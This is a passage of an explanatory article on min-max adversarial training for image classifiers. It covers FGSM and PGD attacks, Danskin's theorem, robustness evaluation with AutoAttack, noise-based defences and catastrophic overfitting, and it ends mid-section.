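# Mismatch between training-time and test-time perturbations in min-max adversarial training

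## How min-max adversarial training works

Min-max adversarial training is used to make machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, withstand adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model mislabels them, even though the correct label hasn't changed. During training, a program searches for the change to each example that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the changed version. Researchers later attack the trained model and measure its accuracy. Those attacks may differ from the changes used in training, and a model that handles one set can fail badly on the other.

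In this field, a perturbation is a change to a model's input, internal activations or weights that should not change the correct answer. The threat model is the stated set of perturbations an attacker may use, together with what the attacker knows.

### The objective

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the method cheap enough to use. They trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on each ordinary digit and the loss on a perturbed copy, and they kept recomputing the copies as the network changed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the idea the form that most later work uses:

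$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In this expression, x is the input, y is its label, θ is the model's weights, and δ is the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, so the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to x can cause. Researchers call the search for this δ the inner maximisation. E averages the worst-case loss over examples from the data distribution D, which in practice means over the training set. The outer minimum is over θ, so the goal of training is to find the weights with the lowest average worst-case loss.

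This objective is attractive because a small enough worst-case loss on an example guarantees that no perturbation in S can fool the model on that example, whatever attack produced it. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and finding it is NP-hard, as de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues note in *Make Some Noise* (2022). In practice, this rules out an exact search for large networks, so training uses a short, approximate one. The perturbations this search produces, called training perturbations, are only a part of S. Perturbation mismatch is a difference between their distribution and the distribution of the perturbations that the model meets at evaluation or in use.

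### One training step

At each step, the program draws a random batch of examples. It holds the weights fixed and searches, separately for each example, for a perturbation that raises the loss. It adds the perturbations to the examples, computes the loss on the altered batch, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. By the time the same example comes up again, the weights have changed, so the program starts a new search and usually finds a different perturbation.

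This weight update treats the worst perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on the weights, so the update needs justification. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. It implies that, for a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, the gradient at the worst-case point gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Neither condition holds for a real network, whose loss has kinks and whose inner search finds only approximate maxima. Their experiments give better support, because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

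### The allowed set and two ways to search it

The most common choice for S is the l-infinity ball, the set of perturbations that change no input value by more than a budget ε. Most of the numbers in this literature come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, for which the usual budget is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. An l2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which lets an attacker concentrate much of the change in a few pixels.

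Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that balls of this kind represent real attackers poorly. They still defend using them as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats, though a model that passes may also fail against those threats.

Why should a 3% change matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answer with a linear model. Give it n inputs and an average weight size of m, and shift every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output moves by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and thousands of tiny shifts that all push the same way add up to a large one. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this reasoning to neural networks:

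$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss along each input value, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each slope. Every value with a non-zero slope therefore moves by the full ε, and the perturbation lands on a corner of the cube. That corner is the worst point in the cube for a two-class linear classifier, but it may not be for a deep network, because the network's loss is curved.

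As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on random noise and tested on FGSM examples, so the training and test perturbations did not match. At a budget of ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, their ordinary MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and training on FGSM examples cut this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% when each pixel moved by plus or minus ε, and at 90.4% when the noise was uniform within the budget. The noise helped so little because random shifts mostly cancel one another instead of adding up.

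Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of their method, takes many small steps in place of one large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and xᵗ is the perturbed input after t steps. If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π returns the point to it. For the l-infinity ball, Π clips each value to within ε of the original. The search usually begins at a random point in the ball. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss where FGSM overshoots.

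Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, which needs one gradient computation per batch, for the weights. FGSM adds one for the input, and PGD with K steps adds K. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 (on the 0–255 scale). This requires eight gradient computations per batch, four times as many as FGSM training. Most of the interest in single-step training comes from this difference.

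To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only gradients. They conceded that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods seldom reach.

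In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) devised a measure of how well the inner search has converged. It is zero when the search has reached a stationary point or a local maximum on the edge of the ball, and larger the further the search has stopped short. With 20 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, step sizes of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust models and the best values of this measure, although the losses of the training perturbations were nearly the same at every step size. The training loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the inner search is working. They also found that the stronger search was worth using late in training but not at the start. The final model was more robust when plain FGSM replaced PGD for the first 20 passes through the training data.

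### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack, so it depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the 7-step PGD used in its training, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

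Each of these figures is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since an attack may miss a harmful perturbation. Random testing does not solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

Accuracy also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence, while a black-box attacker can at most query the model, or must craft perturbations on a substitute that may not work on the target. The same CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 64.2% of 7-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy, 14 percentage points more than in the white-box test. Carlini and colleagues insist on white-box evaluation, on the principle from cryptography that security should not depend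 on keeping the design secret.

White-box access helps little if the attacker runs a standard attack rather than an adaptive one, which is designed for the particular defence. Some defences make gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. This is called gradient masking, and it makes standard PGD fail even if the model is not robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested by their designers with adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. They used existing techniques, but chose loss functions better and took more care.

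Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to automate as much of that care as possible. Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy;
- the same search with a loss that does not change when a model scales up its output scores, a trick that can flatten the cross-entropy gradient to zero;
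- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

A test example counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 was from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, ending at 44.04%, which is a fair part of why PGD training kept its reputation. For models that use randomness when they predict, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the noise on the search.

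AutoAttack remains the standard test of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical in reporting results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, another gradient attack with a different loss, and AutoAttack, by default at a budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists at this budget. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, from a model with 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, offered it as a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues hold that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for an unusual defence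 than for a model with plain adversarial training, on which standard gradient attacks work best.

Results also depend on the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. If the rest of the set-up is unchanged, the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the batches, the random starting points of PGD and any noise that the method adds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with five seeds and got a clean test error of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. De Jorge and colleagues average their results over three seeds, which is so few that a method that collapses on one seed in ten can easily look stable.

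### Three forms of mismatch

The training attack may produce a narrower range of perturbations than the test attack, even when both stay inside the same ball. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets overfitted to the restricted set of examples it produces and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close to linear across the ball, so FGSM lands near the points that PGD would find and works reasonably well as a training attack. Researchers use the term catastrophic overfitting when a network suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks but remains robust to FGSM. The problem is not limited to FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples.

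A test perturbation may instead be of a different kind or strength and fall outside S. The min-max objective gives no guarantee there, so robustness has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 and then varied the attack. Accuracy under PGD dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3, but the network kept much of its accuracy against l2 perturbations, which were not used in training. Carlini and colleagues would not count a failure outside the stated threat model as a break of the defence, since its designers never claimed to cover it. Such a failure still matters to anyone who has to rely on the model.

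A defence can also cause mismatch by adding its own noise to inputs, activations or weights. Training usually redraws this noise at every step. At evaluation, the designer may keep redrawing it, reuse a single draw for every prediction, or switch it off. In the last two cases, the model runs under different conditions from those it was trained in. Reusing a single draw also changes what an attacker can find out. Carlini and colleagues accept noise drawn fresh at each prediction as a legitimate secret, as long as its distribution is public. They reject a fixed random vector added to a model's output, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

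## Why training protects only against the perturbations it covers

Because the inner search is only approximate, the training loop does not minimise the min-max objective itself. If A(θ, x, y) stands for the perturbation that the training attack returns, the loop lowers the left-hand side of this inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+A(\theta,x,y), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

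The inequality holds because A is a member of S, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. A low value on the left can mean that the network is correct across all of S, or that its weights have reached a point where the attack returns harmless perturbations and misses the harmful ones. Each weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, so it neither penalises nor directly rewards weights that mislead the attack.

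Mądry and colleagues trained one of their smaller CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with a perturbation budget of 8. It classified 90.9% of FGSM test examples correctly but 0.0% of 7-step PGD examples, although both attacks had the same budget. A network of the same design trained without adversarial examples classified 1.2% of the PGD examples correctly.

Even a full description of S and the budget does not determine which perturbations training uses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) measures how evenly perturbations of 500 photographs spread over the pixels. With the distance metric and solver held fixed, switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score) changed the pattern, and so did changing the solver. The paper explains that the usual budget is well beyond the distance at which many images first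 become misclassified. The ball around such an image therefore contains a whole region of successful perturbations, and the details of the attack determine which ones it finds.

### Danskin's theorem and approximate maximisers

Danskin's theorem connects the gradient at a single perturbation to the worst-case loss. Fix one example and write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x+δ, y) over δ in S. Suppose that S is compact (for the balls used here, closed and bounded) and that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and the slope is

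$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

where δ* ranges over all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. This is convenient, because the best δ generally moves when the weights move, and one might expect the derivative to need an extra term for that movement. It does not, roughly because a small shift of δ around a maximum has only a second-order effect on the loss.

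Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary, that the gradient at any maximiser gives a descent direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes it with a counterexample in which a step based on an optimal adversarial example raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate. The problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose two tie, with loss gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step of size η along −(1, 1) lowers the loss at the first by 2η but raises it at the second by η, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered both. The published proof wrongly infers that the worst-case loss must fall in the direction opposite the gradient because it rises along the gradient. At a tie, the worst-case loss has a kink and can rise in both directions.

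Exact ties between maxima may be rare in trained networks, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with almost equal losses around the same image, at angles close to 90° to one another. A weight update of ordinary size can lower the loss at one of these maxima and raise it at another.

More goes wrong when the search returns something that is not a maximiser at all. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* illustrates this with a network that has a single weight:

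$$\min_\theta \max_{-1\le x'\le 1} \max(\theta x', 0)^2$$

The only training example is the input 0 with target 0, and the attacker may move the input anywhere between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst input is x' = 1. The loss there is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2, so training on that input would reduce θ. But x' = 0 is a stationary point, where the loss and its gradients with respect to x' and θ are all zero. As long as the search returns this point, θ stays at 1.

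On this problem, FGSM starts from the clean input, where the slope is zero, so it does not move. The training loss under FGSM is therefore zero for every θ, while the true worst-case loss is θ². PGD with a random start also does not move if it starts below zero, which happens half the time.

Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds only local maxima. They suggest applying Danskin's theorem to a subset S′ of the allowed perturbations S, chosen so that the local maximum PGD found is the highest point in S′. The gradient then gives a descent direction for the loss against an adversary restricted to S′. The theorem gives no protection outside S′, which is just the region where PGD's search succeeded.

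There are theorems for inexact searches, but they need conditions that training does not supply. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers, meaning points whose value lies within a set tolerance of the true maximum. PGD comes with no such tolerance, since it can stop at a stationary point of any height. Wang and colleagues use their convergence measure instead. If the inner search always brings it below τ, the average squared gradient of the worst-case objective falls, as training goes on, towards a floor of at most

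$$\frac{2\kappa^2 \tau}{\mu}$$

Here κ is an upper bound on how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves downwards around its peak. More training does not remove this floor, but a better inner search lowers it. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input, which implies a single peak in each ball. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima, which contradicts this assumption.

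The practical case for adversarial training remains empirical and limited in scope. According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), the method seems to produce robust networks, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

### Noise and the directions it leaves out

A linear model makes the effect of coverage exact. Let the prediction be f(x) = w·x + b, with squared loss, and add random noise ξ to each input. The noise is independent of the data, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of the noise on each input, and the other entries record how the noise on different inputs varies together. Write r = w·x + b − y for the error on the clean input. Then

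$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(r + w^\top\xi)^2\big] = r^2 + 2r\,w^\top\mathbb{E}[\xi] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\xi)^2\big] = r^2 + w^\top\Sigma\, w$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same as training on clean inputs with an added penalty wᵀΣw, and this holds for noise of any size. If the noise has equal variance in every direction, the penalty is proportional to the squared length of w, and the training is ridge regression. If the noise has no variance in some direction, weight in that direction adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can rely on that direction as heavily as the clean data allow.

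Take two features that both equal the label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the best bias is zero. Put noise of variance 1 on feature 1 only. The training error is

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + w_1^2$$

and the weights (0, 1) bring it to exactly zero. The model ignores the noisy feature and relies entirely on the quiet one. Now move the same noise to feature 2. The error becomes w₂² = 1, which is what a model that always outputs zero would get. A perfect training result and a useless model go together here because the training noise never touched the feature that the model came to depend on.

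Suppose instead that each training draw picks one of the two features at random and puts the noise there. Each feature then has an average variance of ½. The noise never falls on both at once, so there is no covariance between them, and the training error is

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_1^2 + w_2^2\big)$$

The best weights are equal by symmetry, and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.4 for each. The error is then 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, whether the test noise falls on feature 1 or feature 2. The table lists the squared error of both models under four test conditions.

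| Noise in training | Weights | No noise | Noise on feature 1 | Noise on feature 2 | Same noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One feature, picked at random | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Diverse training helps a good deal in this example, but it makes the model slightly wrong on clean inputs, because the weights add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The model also does worse than the narrow model on the noise that the narrow model trained on, and it is only partly prepared for a combination that training never produced. When the same random value is added to both features at once, its error is 0.68, while a model trained on that noise would get 0.5.

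How much of this carries over to neural networks? Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, answers for small, independent noise with the same variance η² on every input. To order η², minimising the noisy squared error is equivalent to minimising the clean error plus η² times the average of

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Noise penalises the slope of the network's output along each input. The derivation also produces a term with second derivatives, but Bishop shows that this term is negligible at the minimum because the best network matches the average target up to an error of order η². For the cross-entropy, the penalty is similar but weights each squared slope by 1/(p(1−p)), where p is the network's output. For the squared loss, the same expansion with a general noise covariance Σ gives the penalty (∇f)ᵀΣ(∇f). A network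 can thus keep a steep slope in any direction that the noise leaves out, just as the linear model can keep a large weight. Bishop's approximation requires small noise, so for a deep network the formula helps explain the mechanism but does not predict robust accuracy.

In *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) extend the linear analysis to other kinds of random changes, such as masking some inputs or blanking out a patch. These also act as quadratic penalties, with a matrix that depends on the covariance of the change and sometimes on the training data. They find that augmentation can improve or damage accuracy on new data by changing which directions the model relies on. More variety therefore does not always help, even without an attacker.

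### One pattern added to every example

The derivation assumed noise with mean zero. At the other extreme is a constant pattern c, the same for every training example, which has a mean but no variance. The prediction becomes

$$w^\top(x + c) + b = w^\top x + (b + w^\top c)$$

and the bias absorbs the pattern completely. For any weights w, lowering b by w·c gives exactly the loss that w would have had on clean data. Σ is zero, so there is no penalty and no pressure to reduce any weight, however large c may be.

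In the two-feature example, suppose the pattern adds 1 to feature 1. The weights (1, 0) with a bias of −1 then give zero training error. On clean inputs, the model outputs y − 1, a squared error of 1, so it depends on the pattern being present. Replacing the pattern c with another fixed vector v shifts the output by w·(v − c), and training does nothing to keep this shift small.

The argument carries over exactly to a neural network whose first layer is fully connected, since each unit in that layer has its own bias. In a convolutional layer, the same bias applies at every position in the image, so it can cancel a uniform shift in brightness (except near the edges) but not an arbitrary pattern. Later layers may need to compensate for such a pattern, but nothing in the training data would reward the network for ignoring changes other than c.

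The penalty comes from variation in the perturbation. If the program adds c to a random half of the examples, the average shift is c/2, which the bias can absorb, and the covariance is ¼ccᵀ. The penalty is then ¼(w·c)², which discourages reliance only on the direction of c. If a designer draws one noise vector at the start and reuses it throughout training, it acts like the constant pattern and produces no penalty, even if it came from a very broad distribution. The breadth matters only if training uses many draws from that distribution.

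### When the test distribution is close to the training distribution

If training and test perturbations differ a little, there is a general limit on the damage. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Let P be the distribution of examples and perturbations in training and Q the one at test, with densities p and q. For fixed weights and a loss between 0 and M,

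$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[L] - \mathbb{E}_Q[L]\big| \;\le\; M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

The average loss under Q exceeds the average under P by the most when the loss is M, its maximum, wherever Q has more probability than P, and 0 everywhere else. The total excess probability is TV(P, Q), so the difference is at most M times TV(P, Q). For the error rate, M is 1, so a distance of 0.1 means the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bound doesn't apply to it unless it is capped.

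Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) use a bound of this type in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* to justify training language models on prompts from a text generator. They allow the loss to lie between −M and M, a range twice as wide, so their bound has a factor of 2M. The bound compares the loss on real prompts with the loss on generated ones, and they assume that the generator's distribution is close to that of real text. For high-dimensional data such as text or images, it is hard to verify from samples that the total variation distance is small.

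The bound is useless when the training noise is continuous and the test noise is one fixed vector v. The training noise has zero probability of equaling v exactly, while the test noise always equals v, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. The bound then guarantees only that two numbers between 0 and M differ by at most M, which is always true. This happens even if v is a typical draw from the training distribution. Total variation does not depend on how close two vectors are, so training on many near-copies of v does not improve the bound.

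A direct argument gives a better bound when the collection of training vectors is finite. Suppose the program picks uniformly from 100 vectors and the test always uses one of them. The distance is 0.99, so the general bound is nearly useless. But if the average error rate over the 100 vectors is 0.5%, no single vector can have an error rate above 50%, because a 50% error rate on one vector already contributes 0.5% to the average. This guarantee is still weak, and it gets weaker as the collection grows.

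### A vector drawn at random or chosen by an attacker

For continuous noise, a useful statement about a single vector depends on where the vector came from. Let F(ξ) be the share of inputs that the model gets wrong when the noise is frozen at ξ. Suppose that with fresh noise, drawn anew for each prediction, the model fails on 2% of inputs on average. The average of F over the noise distribution is then also 2%. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average:

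$$\Pr\big[F(\xi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big] \;\le\; \frac{0.02}{1/2} = 0.04$$

At most 4% of draws can therefore fail on half the inputs or more, and at most 2% can fail on every input. If someone draws a vector at random from the same distribution, independently of the trained weights, and then freezes it, there is at least a 96% chance that it fails on fewer than half the inputs.

An average error of 2% over random vectors does not limit the error an attacker can cause by choosing the vector. A model could have this average and still be wrong on half the inputs for 4% of draws, as long as it is perfect on the other 96%. The attacker needs only one bad draw, and trying 100 random seeds would find one with a probability of about 98%. An attacker with gradients does not need to sample and can search directly for vectors that random drawing would never produce. An experiment that fixes one random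 draw therefore tests a typical vector from the distribution, and a good result is weak evidence about a vector that someone has searched for.

Freezing the noise also changes the pattern of failures in a way that the average does not show. With fresh noise, a bad draw spoils one prediction and the next draw may be fine. If every copy of a product uses the same bad frozen vector, they all fail repeatedly on the same inputs.

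### How far random diversity falls short of the worst case

The two-feature example makes random diversity look like a fair substitute for an attack. With thousands of inputs it is not. Take a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, a weight of 0.01 on each and a budget of 8/255. If every pixel moves by the full budget in a random direction, the typical change in the score, measured as a standard deviation, is

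$$0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$$

The worst case, from the εmn formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, is

$$0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

The ratio is √3072, or about 55. Even a very long training run would almost certainly never produce the bad perturbations by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, the probability that random signs shift the score by even half the worst case is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶.

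Unlike the noise that touched only one feature, this noise has variance in every direction, so it penalizes every weight, but the penalty is far too small. For squared loss it is about 0.0003, the square of 0.017. If the clean error is zero, the worst perturbation adds about 0.93, which is about 3,072 times as much. Stronger noise cannot close the gap within the limits of an image, because random noise would have to move each pixel by about 443 levels to give the score a typical shift of 0.96, and the scale has only 255.

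Equal weights favour the attacker most. In general, the worst shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while the random shift is ε times the Euclidean length of w. The two are equal if a single pixel carries all the weight, but image classifiers draw on many pixels at once.

Random noise doesn't coordinate changes across pixels the way a gradient step does. This is why even N-FGSM, a training method from de Jorge and colleagues that uses a lot of noise, includes a gradient step.

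## How single-step training overfits to its own attack

FGSM computes the gradient only at the clean image, then perturbs the image in a single step without evaluating the network at any point in between. A network can therefore classify both the clean and the perturbed image correctly but misclassify an image halfway between them, and FGSM training will not correct the error.

Suppose that the loss at a distance t along the FGSM direction is

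$$L(t) = 0.1 + 12\,\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\Big(1-\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\Big), \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon$$

At the clean image the loss is 0.1, so the network gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. The loss rises from there, so FGSM moves straight to t = ε, where the loss is 0.1 again. At t = ε/2 the loss is 3.1 and the correct label has a probability of only 4.5%, so at least one of the other nine classes has a higher one. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches this peak in two steps. FGSM training never computes the loss there, so it updates the weights as if the network already resisted attacks on this image.

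For a smooth loss, a second-order approximation gives the general condition:

$$L(x+\varepsilon s) - L(x) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, s^\top H s$$

Here g is the gradient at the clean image, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, s is the vector of its signs, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. The first term is the increase in loss that FGSM relies on. The second is the effect of curvature, and it cancels the first when sᵀHs falls to −2‖g‖₁/ε. When the budget ε is larger, less curvature is enough to cancel the first term, which is consistent with the finding that FGSM training fails more readily at larger budgets.

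Once the single attack step stops raising the loss on some images, training on them is close to ordinary training, which doesn't keep the loss surface flat. The surface can then curve around more images, until almost none of the training examples test the network's robustness.

### From a degenerate minimum to a sudden collapse

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described this failure as a second solution to the training problem. Instead of becoming robust, a flexible enough model can reach what they call a degenerate minimum, which *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes as

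$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)$$

where x′ ranges over the whole ball. Their evidence was that FGSM examples computed on such models were easy to classify even for undefended models. If the trained models had only memorised the patterns that FGSM produces, those patterns should still have fooled other networks. Instead, the attack itself had become worse at producing harmful perturbations.

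This is a form of gradient masking, since the harmful perturbations still exist. The paper proposed training with either a multi-step attack or perturbations computed on other, already trained models, whose gradients the new model cannot change.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that this failure can happen suddenly and named it catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255, ended with 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. When they stopped training before the collapse, the network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD but only 71.14% on clean images.

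Unlike ordinary overfitting, which shows up on images the network has not seen, catastrophic overfitting reduces PGD accuracy to zero on the training images too. The preprint *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) therefore defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack, and also reports it with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool.

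Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to the narrow range of training perturbations. FGSM from a clean image moves each pixel by ε, by −ε or not at all, so the network never trains on the values in between. They concluded that training examples must span the whole threat model. In their main experiments, a random starting point with a moderate step prevented the collapse. A step of 2ε, which pushes every perturbation to the boundary of the ball, caused it again despite the random start. Both results fit this explanation, but also the simpler one that the longer step overshoots.

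### Gradients that stop agreeing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, distinguished between the two explanations with one experiment. They trained with 10-step PGD but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the ball, where every pixel changes by exactly ε or −ε. As with FGSM, the network therefore never trained on intermediate values. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM, averaged over five seeds. Restricting perturbations to corners evidently does no harm if the search picks the right corner.

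They then looked at why FGSM picks the wrong one. FGSM finds the worst point in the ball if the gradient is the same everywhere in it, so they measured how far the gradient at the clean image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient alignment, with the noise η drawn uniformly from the ball, is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are at right angles. In an FGSM run with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the collapse came around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. PGD accuracy on the test set fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that point, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so for some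 twenty epochs FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD while using less computation.

A tiny network made it possible to see how the gradients become misaligned. It had a single convolutional layer with four filters and, when trained at 10/255, collapsed like the deep network. One filter had become an edge detector of a kind known to amplify pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

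For a network with one such filter, the alignment depends on which of its units (the filter's outputs at different places in the image) are active, because only active units pass on a gradient. If all the units have equal output weights, the alignment for one image and one noise draw is

$$\frac{a_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{a_{\text{clean}}\; a_{\text{noisy}}}}$$

where the three quantities are the shares of units active on both images, on the clean one and on the noisy one. Suppose that the filter's output is mostly just below zero on the clean image, so that 2% of units are active, and that faint noise switches on half of them. The overlap cannot exceed 2%, so the alignment is at most 0.02/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.2. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

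This work explains how FGSM fails but not why training produces a curved loss surface. It led to a remedy, GradAlign, which penalises misalignment directly.

### Why the surface bends

To look for a cause, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, changed the data instead of the attack. To each CIFAR-10 image they added a faint pattern that depended only on its class:

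$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

The patterns v(y) are easy to tell apart, and β sets how far they move each pixel. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images did not collapse. With the patterns added, it collapsed when β was close to the budget. When β was much smaller, the network did not use the patterns and behaved as it did without them. When β was much larger, an attacker could not erase the patterns, so the network could use them and still be robust.

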